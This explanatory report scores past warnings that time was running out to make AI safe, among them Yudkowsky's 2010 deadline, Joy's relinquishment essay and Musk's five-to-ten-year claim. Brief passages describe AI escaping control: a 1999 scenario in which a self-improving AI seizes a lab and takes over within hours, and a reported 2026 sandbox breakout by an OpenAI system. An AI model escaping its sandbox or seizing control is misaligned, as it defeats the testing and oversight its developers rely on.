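# Past claims that time was running out to make AI safe, and what became of them

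## What it means to say that time is running out, and how to check it

Since about 2000, researchers, company heads and campaigners who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have repeatedly said that little time is left to shape it. They fear that AI systems could do great harm, through misuse or by acting against their operators' wishes, and that some precautions only work if taken beforehand. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, wrote of a "last chance to assert control" over robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warned that governments may soon lose the ability to restrain AI development. Many similar warnings appeared in between, and some of their dates have passed, so those warnings can be checked against what happened. Checking them requires a few defined terms and a consistent way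 of scoring.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. These definitions stay close to the glossary in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, where Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that other authors' definitions are not equivalent to theirs. For instance, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AGI to have the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100% on tests built for people. Because definitions differ, two people who both say "before AGI arrives" can mean quite different years.

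### The parts of a window claim

In this report, a window claim is a statement that some action on AI will soon become impossible, useless or much harder. A complete window claim specifies who must act, what they must do, the deadline, and what ends the chance to act (the closing mechanism).

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, specifies most of this in unusual detail. Barnett wants governments to trace existing AI chips, keep chip-making concentrated in few places, develop ways to monitor what the chips are running, follow what new models can do, and talk to their rivals. The chance to act ends if chips scatter beyond tracking, or if someone trains a model too dangerous to contain. Barnett doesn't give a date. Nobody currently knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, so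 governments may notice the point of no return only after passing it. That is a legitimate reason to leave out the date, but without one there is no year by which the claim could be shown to be wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is even vaguer. Its claim that the opportunity for good governance "may not remain open indefinitely" would be true of nearly any opportunity.

A window claim usually depends on a forecast, and people often treat the two as one thing. But either can be right when the other is wrong. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives both a forecast and advice in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026. The forecast is that if AI keeps improving with added computing power for another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The advice is that the law should require outside testing of the most powerful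 models and let the government block dangerous ones. If AI doesn't reach that level until 2040, the testing law might still have been right in 2026, because Amodei rests much of the case for it on hacking abilities that models already had. The forecast could also come true on time and the advice still be bad, if the law tested for the wrong dangers.

The deadline for starting protective work depends on both when the danger is expected and how long the work takes. If the danger arrives in year *T* and the work takes *L* years, the last good year to start is *T* − *L*. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks the safety research will take five years can consistently say that time runs out in 2030. The absence of AGI in 2031 would not refute that claim.

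Nobody knows *T*, the date the danger arrives, so there is seldom a particular day after which it is too late to start. Suppose the danger is equally likely to arrive at any moment between the start of 2030 and the start of 2040, and the work takes five years. Work that begins at the start of 2028 ends at the start of 2033 and has a 70% chance of being in time. Work that begins at the start of 2030 has a 50% chance. Each year of delay lowers the chance by ten percentage points, and no single year stands out as the last one in which to start. Many stated deadlines are probably round numbers used to summarize a gradual decline like this.

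### What ends the chance

The most obvious way for time to run out is for a dangerous technology to arrive. Until a company trains a model that can help build weapons, there is no such model to steal or delete. Afterwards the company can delete the model, but, as Barnett points out, it may have no way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips, and the largest publicly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a household hard drive. Policing also gets harder, because training a frontier model (one of the most capable general models of its time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few chips are needed to run it.

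A capability can also spread until nobody can withdraw it. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that a model uses to turn inputs into outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosting sites can take such a model down, but that determined people can still get copies that others have saved.

Know-how spreads as well, and one can roughly estimate the deadline this creates. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Take a model that needs 10,000 chips to train today. At the slow rate, a single chip could do the same job in the same time after a little over eight years. At the fast rate, it would take a little over two. Both answers assume the chance ends in the same way, so someone could be right about that and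 still be wrong about the date by six years.

In a race, by contrast, the action stays physically possible but becomes too risky. If one country halts its largest AI projects while its rival carries on, it could fall behind, so each waits for the other and neither stops. Races can be reversed, though. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply and still agreed, in the START treaties, to invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites.

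Laws and industries also settle into a fixed form. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that people have the most choice when they first introduce a technology, after which their choices harden into "material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) applies the passage to early AI hearings in the US Congress. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, observes, for example, that industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. This hardening caused delay and a long political fight, but the countries still cleaned up their cars.

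Time can also run out because public attention fades. A legislator may find the votes for a safety law after a frightening accident, but two quiet years later the same bill may not get a hearing, even if the technology hasn't changed. Attention also comes back, so it is doubtful that a chance lost this way was the last one. Amodei describes policymakers who for years would consider little beyond a hands-off approach, and who became more open to acting in 2026, after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed what AI could do to computer security.

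Sometimes the work takes longer than the time left. Bengio and colleagues write in the safety report that companies could make some improvements to the security of their model weights fairly quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would likely take years. A company that starts that slower work a month before it trains a model worth stealing has started too late. Training people also takes years, so a doctoral student who begins when the danger is two years away will not graduate in time to help.

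The mechanism a claim relies on matters a good deal, because some mechanisms can be reversed. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the option to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a dangerous model and continued progress in training methods. Barnett rates six more as difficult to reverse, and the other four, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspection, as reversible. Anyone who announces a last chance because of one of those four is probably overstating the case.

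### Why acting early can fail too

Even if windows close, acting at once, whatever the odds, may not be the safe course. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic reason for doubt in 1980, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

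Amodei gives an example from AI policy. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or might misbehave on its own, but could not tell what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei argues that a law written then could easily have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. So the company backed disclosure rules first, and asked for binding tests only in 2026. This view suited Anthropic, which such a law would have regulated, but people with no such interest describe the same problem. Bengio and colleagues, in the safety report, call it the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

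People have controlled some technologies, which the dilemma, read strictly, would rule out. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes several decades of successes. Many new machines caused harm in familiar ways, so regulators could understand an engine's exhaust, for example, without knowing how the engine worked. In nuclear power and aviation, nobody could calculate every possible failure, so engineers added many layers of backup. But the article also lists artificial intelligence among the harder cases, technologies so loosely defined that a law that targets them by name is likely to miss the risk.

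Collingridge's own remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He advised keeping several options open and being wary of anything with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs or specialised infrastructure. Most of what Barnett recommends fits this advice. A register of AI chips, for example, means that a later government could step in if it wanted to, and it stops nobody from building anything in the meantime. A register introduced ten years too soon wastes some money, but a permanent ban introduced that early may do much more harm. So what each warning asked for matters as well as its date.

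### Four verdicts

Once a deadline has passed, we can check whether the action was still available, and on what terms. A claim is premature if people could still take the action on much the same terms after the deadline. It is borne out if they had lost the option by about the stated time. It is answered if someone took the action in time, so the warning was never tested. It is undecided if it has no date, is too vague to check, or has a deadline still ahead. By this standard, Barnett's claim and the California claim are both undecided.

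None of these verdicts depends on whether a disaster happened. A premature warning may have been right about the danger and wrong about the year, and a warning can be borne out by the loss of an option even if no one has been harmed yet.

"Much the same terms" calls for judgment. If a treaty needed ten signatures at the deadline and needs twelve a year later, little has changed. If two of the countries that must sign have gone to war in the meantime, the treaty may still be formally possible, but the terms are no longer much the same.

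Claims that people acted on are the hardest to learn from. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that moving DNA between organisms could cause a catastrophe. Researchers paused the experiments, assessed the risk, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and nothing terrible followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* leaves open whether the scientists managed the risk well or took a dangerous step and were lucky. A warning that people acted on should therefore count as neither a correct prediction nor a false alarm.

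Some claims need a split verdict because they combine two actions or two mechanisms that turned out differently. Claims that there is still time have to be tested in the same way as claims that time is running out. Someone who says that nothing need happen before 2030 is wrong if the chance to act is lost in 2027. Undecided claims need to be listed separately, because otherwise the people who never name a date end up with the best records.

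### An invented claim, worked through

In a hypothetical example, an AI program can work out from a photograph of a key how to cut a copy. In January 2020 a locksmith writes to a newspaper: "Parliament must license key-reading software by the end of 2023. By then it will open any lock in the country, and free copies will be on every laptop."

Parliament must introduce a licence by the end of 2023, and the program's spread is what would end the chance to act. The remark about opening any lock is a forecast of what the program will be able to do, so it is set aside. A licence may be a good idea even if the program still fails on half the country's locks in 2023.

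Suppose instead that in January 2024 one company owns the program, rents it out over the internet and has never let anyone else have a copy. Parliament has done nothing, but it could still pass the law it could have passed in 2020, with the same single company to license, so the claim was premature. If an employee leaks the program in 2026, the claim will still have been premature, but the locksmith will have been right about how the chance would end, and any member of parliament who laughed at the letter in 2024 should have to explain why.

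Suppose instead that the software leaked in the summer of 2023, before there was any law. Then the claim was borne out, even if no burglar has used the software yet, and a columnist who had replied that there was no hurry before 2030 was wrong. If only the version for house keys leaked, and the version for car keys stayed on the company's computers, the claim was borne out for houses but premature for cars.

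If Parliament passed the licence in 2022 and no leak ever came, the claim was answered. The locksmith will say the law worked, the company will say it would never have been so careless, and nobody can settle which is right. Parliament might also have run into the Collingridge dilemma by licensing software that reads photographs a year before somebody worked out how to copy a key from the sound it makes in the lock. If the locksmith had written only that Parliament must act "before it is too late", the claim would be undecided and would probably stay that way.

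## 1999 to 2005: a 2010 deadline set by fear of nanotechnology

The first real deadline to score came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted AI to arrive sooner. On 1 January 2000, when he was 20, he put online a long plan for bringing about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but could repeatedly redesign itself, using its improved abilities each time. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

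Yudkowsky called 2010 "the probable deadline for beating other, more destructive technologies into play", though he didn't think it was the most likely date for such a machine. Of those technologies, he feared nanotechnology most. He used the word more narrowly than people do now, to mean tiny machines called assemblers, which would build things by putting atoms exactly where a design called for them. The engineer Eric Drexler had made the idea famous in the 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Assemblers could presumably build more assemblers, so anyone who had a few could soon have as many weapons as they wanted.

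### Where the year 2010 came from

Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others arrived first. In a 1995 *Wired* article, Drexler had predicted nanotechnology for 2015. Starting from such guesses, Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012. After more news of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. On the same basis, he expected AI in 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, in 2040.

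Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive about ten years before AI and to end in catastrophe. He thought powerful organisations would develop nanotech weapons as fast as they could, keep everyone else away from them, and use them at once for blackmail or attack. Other people would try to steal the weapons or hack their way in. He argued that nanotech weapons would have none of the built-in limits that made nuclear war unlikely. In an essay he last revised in 1999, he called deliberate misuse a virtual certainty and guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes the essay at length.

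Yudkowsky also admitted in the plan that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture. He couldn't find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, or of what people could do with it at each one, so he had little basis for being nearly certain how it would end.

In the 1999 essay he argued that only a superintelligence could help. Civilisation would keep changing until it either built one or wiped itself out, because no other condition was stable, and a sufficiently powerful mind could prevent the war. Uploading might also have produced such a mind, but he thought it was thirty years behind nanotechnology and hard to speed up. He thought AI was only ten years behind, and that money could speed it up fairly easily. If enough people worked on it, AI might arrive in 2010 instead of 2020, just in time.

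For scoring, the action was to build a superintelligence, the deadline was 2010, and the closing mechanism was the arrival of nanotech weapons. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020, but that the deadline increasingly looked more like 2005. He also planned for missing it. People might build survival stations in space, or design a crude seed AI in advance to run on the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. If the prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war, a store of AI research in Australia might give the survivors a better start next time.

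### The Singularity Institute's first plans

A few months before the plan appeared, Yudkowsky posted a playful "hoped-for timeline", *The next 100 months* (1999), to a mailing list. In it, a future Singularity Institute borrows the world's spare computing power and starts its seed AI on 8 January 2008. The program begins rewriting itself at 9 a.m. US Eastern time. By 10 a.m. it has taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement, and by 2 p.m. the Singularity has happened everywhere, with "no time to panic".

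Yudkowsky estimated that the plan would need about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to keep going for at least three years. Volunteers would write the core of the AI in the open, as they had written the Linux operating system. Companies would then build an industry on top of it, and their profits would pay for further progress. He wanted politicians to stay out of the way, and wrote that supporters should be ready to oppose AI regulation, or to evade it if it passed.

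Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki, its official mission was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". As Garfinkel understands it, the nanotechnology argument was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute. Within weeks, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan obsolete because he now thought a small private team could build the seed AI without an industry behind it.

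That change of mind also turned the deadline into a forecast. In 2000 he had called 2010 the date by which somebody had to finish. In a 2001 passage that Garfinkel quotes, the Institute's own AI was expected to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", though this was described as only a guess that depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky was bolder in his message *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), telling another member of a mailing list that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date. He said this was mainly because he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand, and nanotechnology was moving much faster than he had expected.

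Another member asked where the plans, the staff and the money were. Yudkowsky answered the next day (2001) that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, and hadn't said he had written it down. The Institute still needed tax-exempt status, a design detailed enough for engineers to work from, the engineers, and somebody to pay them. It got tax-exempt status in April 2001. That July it began work on Flare, a programming language meant to help in building the AI, but cancelled the project in 2003.

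### Bill Joy's last chance

Joy's essay in *Wired* came out three months after the plan. Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems and much more prominent than Yudkowsky. He had started to worry in the autumn of 1998, after meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and hearing that people would merge with robots. He had not worried much about nanotechnology, because physicists had persuaded him that it might never work, or at least not soon. Then in the summer of 1999 a physicist told him that electronic parts made of single molecules had become practical, and he reread the chapters on danger in Drexler's book.

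Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years" and an intelligent robot possible by 2030. He was alarmed that robots, engineered organisms and assemblers might all copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a replicator released by accident could spread until it had destroyed the living world. Nanotechnology enthusiasts called this the "gray goo" problem. Making a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, but he feared that knowledge alone would be enough for these new technologies, and that companies all over the world would have it.

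He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous research and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He rejected defensive shields because he thought they would probably be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. Relinquishment would require governments to inspect laboratories and companies on a scale nobody had tried before, and scientists to refuse to work on weapons and report those who did. He pointed out that the United States had unilaterally given up biological weapons, and that countries had then banned them by treaty in 1972.

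Joy's warning about time drew on the history of the atomic bomb. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology. The proposal failed, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the chance to avoid an arms race was lost. Joy thought the same could happen again, and faster, because the last step to a self-replicating machine might come suddenly. He gave no date for the last chance to stop, but the research would have to be given up before it succeeded, so his essay implies a deadline of about 2020 for nanotechnology and 2030 for intelligent robots.

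Advocates of nanotechnology were setting deadlines too. Mike Treder's think tank, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, wanted governments to study the technology immediately and agree on some worldwide restrictions before anyone could build a "nanofactory", a machine that would make large products with atomic precision, including more nanofactories. It did not want a race or a ban. Treder (2005) wrote in *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams* that the technology might exist by 2010, likely would by 2015 and almost certainly would by 2020, and that there wasn't much time.

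The same month, in a commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (2005), the think tank reported that the AI researcher Doug Lenat expected a singularity in less than ten years. Lenat was collecting millions of common-sense facts in a system called Cyc. He had earlier written Eurisko, the program that Yudkowsky, in his plan, called the best existing example of a seed AI.

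Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of the Singularity, forecast great changes without announcing a last chance or telling people what to do. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk in July 2010, Vinge (2010) reported that friends kept asking whether we were on schedule, and said he still held to the same dates. He also disagreed with Joy about whether the future would need us, arguing that even superhuman machines would be wise to keep people as a backup.

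### No assemblers, and no seed AI by 2020

The years 2010 and 2020 passed without an assembler. Treder's group had already pushed its dates back by about five years in *CRN at Five Years Old* (Treder 2008), which described nanofactories as almost certain by 2020 to 2025. Treder acknowledged that the group had based its appeals to governments on the need for immediate action, and that without this urgency its other arguments might be only of academic interest for a long time.

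In June 2015, the year of Drexler's old prediction, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* found little agreement about whether such manufacturing was possible, and concluded that it did not yet pose a significant risk. Drexler and a colleague thought it might come within a decade with substantial investment. The other scientists GiveWell consulted thought it was further away.

GiveWell's review also suggests why announcements of spending on nanotechnology were a poor guide to when assemblers would arrive. The US government was putting more than $1.5 billion a year into the field, but none of it funded a focused effort to build anything like an assembler, and most of it paid for other work on very small things. Someone who shortened a forecast after seeing the headline figure in 2000 could easily have mistaken money for materials research for money for assemblers.

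Scientists have got better at moving atoms. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026) describes microscopes that place atoms automatically, including one that built a prototype computer memory in many thousands of steps. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported building small carbon structures at chosen spots on silicon. A month later, in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), a team at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported adding carbon atoms to a silicon surface and removing silicon atoms. These experiments used specially designed molecules as tools, but they "do not constitute a molecular assembler", as the commentary *Mechanosynthesis: From Theory to Experiment* (2026) puts it.

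Yudkowsky's deadline was therefore premature. In 2010 nobody had nanotech weapons, and anyone who wanted to build a superintelligence could still try, with better computers than in 2000. His nanotechnology forecast also failed, despite its wide range, because he had given a 95% chance to something that didn't happen.

Nobody had built his seed AI by 2020, the latest date in the Institute's forecast, so the forecast was wrong. The deadline itself proved wrong because the nanotech weapons never appeared. The lack of a seed AI doesn't count against the deadline, since he had never claimed that people would meet it. He also seems to have had the order of the two technologies backwards. AI advanced faster, and researchers have since trained AI programs to steer the microscopes, in one case to pull molecules out of a layer one at a time.

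The 2005 claim by Treder's group was also premature, since governments can still commission all the studies the group wanted. Joy's claim was premature about nanotechnology, because in 2020 governments could have given up assembler research at least as easily as in 2000. There were no assemblers to dismantle, and hardly anyone was working on them. His claim about intelligent robots is undecided until 2030, though giving up AI research would now mean closing a large industry, which it would not have meant in 2000. His claim about engineered plagues is also undecided, because he gave no comparable date for them. Lenat's forecast, which ran to 2015, was wrong. Vinge's latest date has not yet passed, and he urged no action, so he made no claim about time running out that could be judged.

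### The same fear and the opposite advice

In his message *Re: Bill Joy again* (2001), Yudkowsky called the threats Joy feared "more or less real" and only the remedies "unworkable". One of his rules for thinking about the future was to assume that, in any large group of people, at least one will do the thing you're worried about. If that's right, a worldwide agreement to stop research would only hand the technology to whoever cheats.

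Others attacked relinquishment too. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), Max More thought Joy's proposal unrealistic. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil argued that the technologies were coming anyway and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight. Joy granted that checking compliance would be hard but thought it could be done. His main example was biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and secretly went on making them.

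But the date mattered at least as much as this disagreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI built in a hurry has a 40% chance of killing everyone, and that ten more years of careful work would cut this to 20%. Suppose also that nanotechnology has a 90% chance of killing everyone during those ten years. Anyone who believed those numbers should have hurried, because hurrying gives humanity a 60% chance of survival and waiting gives it only 8% (a 10% chance of surviving the nanotechnology times an 80% chance of then surviving the AI).

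Without the danger from nanotechnology, and with everything else the same, hurrying still gives a 60% chance, but waiting gives 80%. Hurrying is the better choice only if the risk from nanotechnology over the ten years is above 25%. A mistake about when assemblers will arrive can therefore lead to bad advice about AI, even if every belief about AI itself is correct.

Yudkowsky was also wrong about AI in 2000, by his own later account. In December 2004, in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he had been mistaken earlier in life about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. The Timelines wiki dates his change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. If you think a superintelligence is bound to be kind, you see no danger in rushing to build one,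 so even a small danger from nanotechnology is reason enough to rush.

He did address the question. The word "Friendly" was in the Institute's mission from the start, and in 2001 he published a long document called *Creating Friendly AI*. But the deadline gave him a reason not to dwell on it. In the plan he wrote that we couldn't risk being picky "at all" about what kind of Singularity we got. He later criticised his early plans, according to Garfinkel, mainly because they had not allowed for how difficult and important alignment would be.

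The Institute never came close to building a seed AI, so we don't know what one built in a hurry would have done. If it had found a rich donor and a design that worked, its programmers might have switched on a superintelligence before they understood the main problem with it, because they wanted to finish before anyone built nanotechnology weapons, which still don't exist. The Institute gradually gave up the plan. From 2007 its mission included fostering a community of researchers. In 2013 it adopted the mission of ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works.

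Following Joy's advice would also have meant governments spending 26 years policing laboratories around the world to prevent a machine that nobody was close to building, and they might have lost some useful medicine and materials. Monitoring the field would have cost less. The people GiveWell interviewed thought that, unless someone ran a huge secret project, a person following the field closely was very unlikely to be surprised by a sudden dangerous advance. They may have been wrong, and Joy plainly disagreed. If they were right, governments could have waited for the first real signs of an assembler before deciding between a race and a ban.

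### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

Garfinkel raised this history in 2022, after Yudkowsky had begun to say that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel took the danger from AI seriously, but he objected that many people were taking their estimates of it from Yudkowsky. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's views no more weight than those of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time. He cited the nanotechnology prediction and the Institute's AI forecast as the two clearest cases of dramatic claims made with too much confidence. The other examples in the post, from 2008 onwards, are more open to dispute.

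He admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he had made a mistake he would want to correct, since he had not fully read everything he described. He granted that it might be unfair to bring up an essay Yudkowsky wrote at about 20. But he still thought the case was informative, because Yudkowsky had thought hard about nanotechnology, was already deeply involved with the people who studied such things, and had reached a belief very similar to his current one, that a new technology would soon kill everyone.

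Some readers were annoyed. One commenter compared the exercise to digging up a person's school essays and attacking their views on communism, and said critics could only do it because Yudkowsky had been honest enough to write his opinions down. On his website, Yudkowsky asks people to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. His defenders added that the 2001 forecast was labelled as a guess, and that 2020 was not a crazy date for human-level AI when seen from 2000.

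Another commenter answered that disavowing an opinion doesn't erase a bad prediction from your record. That's true, and Yudkowsky's later views don't change the verdict on the 2010 deadline. But whether he learned from the mistake matters a good deal in deciding whether to trust him now, and the commenters disagreed about whether he had. One could find nothing in which he explained what the nanotechnology error had taught him. Another pointed to a later essay in which he mentions a "teenaged futurist", plainly himself, who in 1999 expected a nanotech war before 2015. He excuses the futurist for not attaching probabilities to the forecast, because almost nobody did so in 1999. This excuse doesn't fit the plan he published on the first day of 2000, which has a 95% range for nanotechnology in its appendix.

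His youth doesn't explain much either, at least for nanotechnology, because more experienced people made much the same mistake. Joy had designed microprocessors and helped found Sun, Treder's group studied nanotechnology full time, and Drexler had written the book that made people afraid of it. All of them named dates for assemblers that have now passed.

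## 2006 to 2022: five-year warnings, claims of ample time, and claims that it was too late

By 2006 the Singularity Institute had mostly stopped trying to build an AI and had started warning people about AI, though it still hoped to write a safe one itself one day. It had set its 2010 target because it feared nanotechnology, but Yudkowsky now thought a badly designed AI was the bigger danger. That year he drafted a chapter for an academic book on global catastrophes, arguing that researchers might build a powerful AI before anyone knew how to give it the right goals. The institute also helped hold the first Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford.

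This left the institute with a warning but no date. Yudkowsky's reason for hurrying didn't depend on a date, and he defended it in late 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. The institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

### A small team that succeeds without warning

They argued about how fast an AI would improve once it began redesigning itself. Yudkowsky thought a single project might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours, a scenario nicknamed "foom".

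Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve its tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep everything private until it can take over the world. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hardly anyone has had such a head start on such an important technology, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

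Hanson listed conditions that would let one competitor get far ahead of the rest, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or rivals who can't find out what the leader is doing. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a project's output feeds back into the project. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. Hanson didn't see why AIs would have more of this kind of advantage than a human team with good tools.

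If Yudkowsky was right that a dozen programmers in a rented office could build such an AI, outsiders would see no huge purchases or series of weaker products beforehand. There also wouldn't be a few months between the team's success and the AI's takeover in which to begin alignment research. That research would have to be finished already, and since nobody could tell whether success was two years away or forty, the only safe choice was to start immediately. The argument is coherent, but it leads to the same advice in 2008, 2015 and 2022. No number of years without such an AI would be evidence against it, so as a claim about how much time was left, it is undecided.

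The picture of the small team now looks wrong, though. Most progress since about 2012 has come from training neural networks on more data with more chips. Frontier models now take tens of thousands of chips to train. The companies that train them have sold the public a series of models, and people could test each one before the next appeared, so they have had years of warning. Yudkowsky conceded part of this in 2017, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players at Go. He wrote that capturing human learning ability with "a ton of gradient descent and a zillion GPUs" seemed easier than he had thought. Gradient descent is the step-by-step adjustment by which a neural network learns, and GPUs are the chips that do the arithmetic.

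Hanson was closer about the scale of the effort, but he also admired Cyc, Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by typing in facts. Language models instead acquired common sense from text through a fairly simple general method, which is more like what Yudkowsky expected. The last stage could also still be sudden, because companies now use their models to help build the next ones (recursivity). But it would happen at one of a few well-known companies, in buildings visible in satellite photographs, so a government that wanted to watch for it would know where to look.

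### Musk gives it five years, ten at most

Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. In November 2014 he wrote in a comment on the website Edge that anyone without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was improving, and that he didn't mean narrow AI. "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," he added. "10 years at most."

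The comment soon disappeared. IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that his spokespeople confirmed it was genuine and said he had meant to email it privately to the site's founder. In a LessWrong discussion, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, one reader guessed that a crank had submitted it under Musk's name, because the second sentence seemed too stupidly overconfident to be his. Benson (2014), in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us*, was reporting the comment by 16 November, so the two dates to check are November 2019 and November 2024.

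Musk's sentence could mean that something terrible would happen within ten years, or only that it would become possible. He called for no action in it, but in July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and urged swift government oversight. He gave no date that time, as far as Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*. Together, the two statements make a window claim that governments had to start overseeing AI before a dangerous general system existed, and that one would exist by 2019 or, at the latest, 2024.

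In November 2019 the most talked-about general AI was GPT-2, a program from OpenAI, the laboratory Musk had helped found in 2015. It wrote fluent paragraphs that tended to drift into nonsense. No general AI had done anything seriously dangerous, and a government could oversee the field about as easily as in 2014. The five-year claim was premature. "The prediction was wrong, happily!" wrote a reader returning to the LessWrong discussion, and another pointed out that the ten-year deadline had not yet passed.

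November 2024 is harder to judge. By then hundreds of millions of people used chatbots, and earlier that year criminals had stolen about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup by faking its executives on a video call. That was a serious crime, but it isn't what Musk meant by digital superintelligences escaping into the internet. In 2014 one LessWrong reader had proposed a much looser test. He would count the prediction as true if, for instance, bots got better than people at captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, because he thought anonymous communication would then collapse. Bots did get better at captchas, in published tests in 2023 and 2024, so Musk was right by that reader's standard. But it is a poor standard, because anonymous communication survived.

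Musk's ten-year claim was also premature, because governments could still act in 2024, and some did. The European Union's AI Act came into force that August. Constantin (2026) points out in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that the Act's list of systemic risks includes loss of control and models that copy themselves. Regulating AI had become harder since 2014 because there was now a rich industry to fight, but Musk had said that dangerous AI would end the chance to act, and had not mentioned lobbying.

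Musk's warning may have been only slightly premature. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI system broke out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the company was testing it. If that was "something seriously dangerous", Musk's ten-year forecast was off by less than two years. The sceptics of his day did worse, or at least took a larger risk of doing so. Reese, in *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019*, thought the kind of AI seen in films was a century or more away.

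### Overpopulation on Mars

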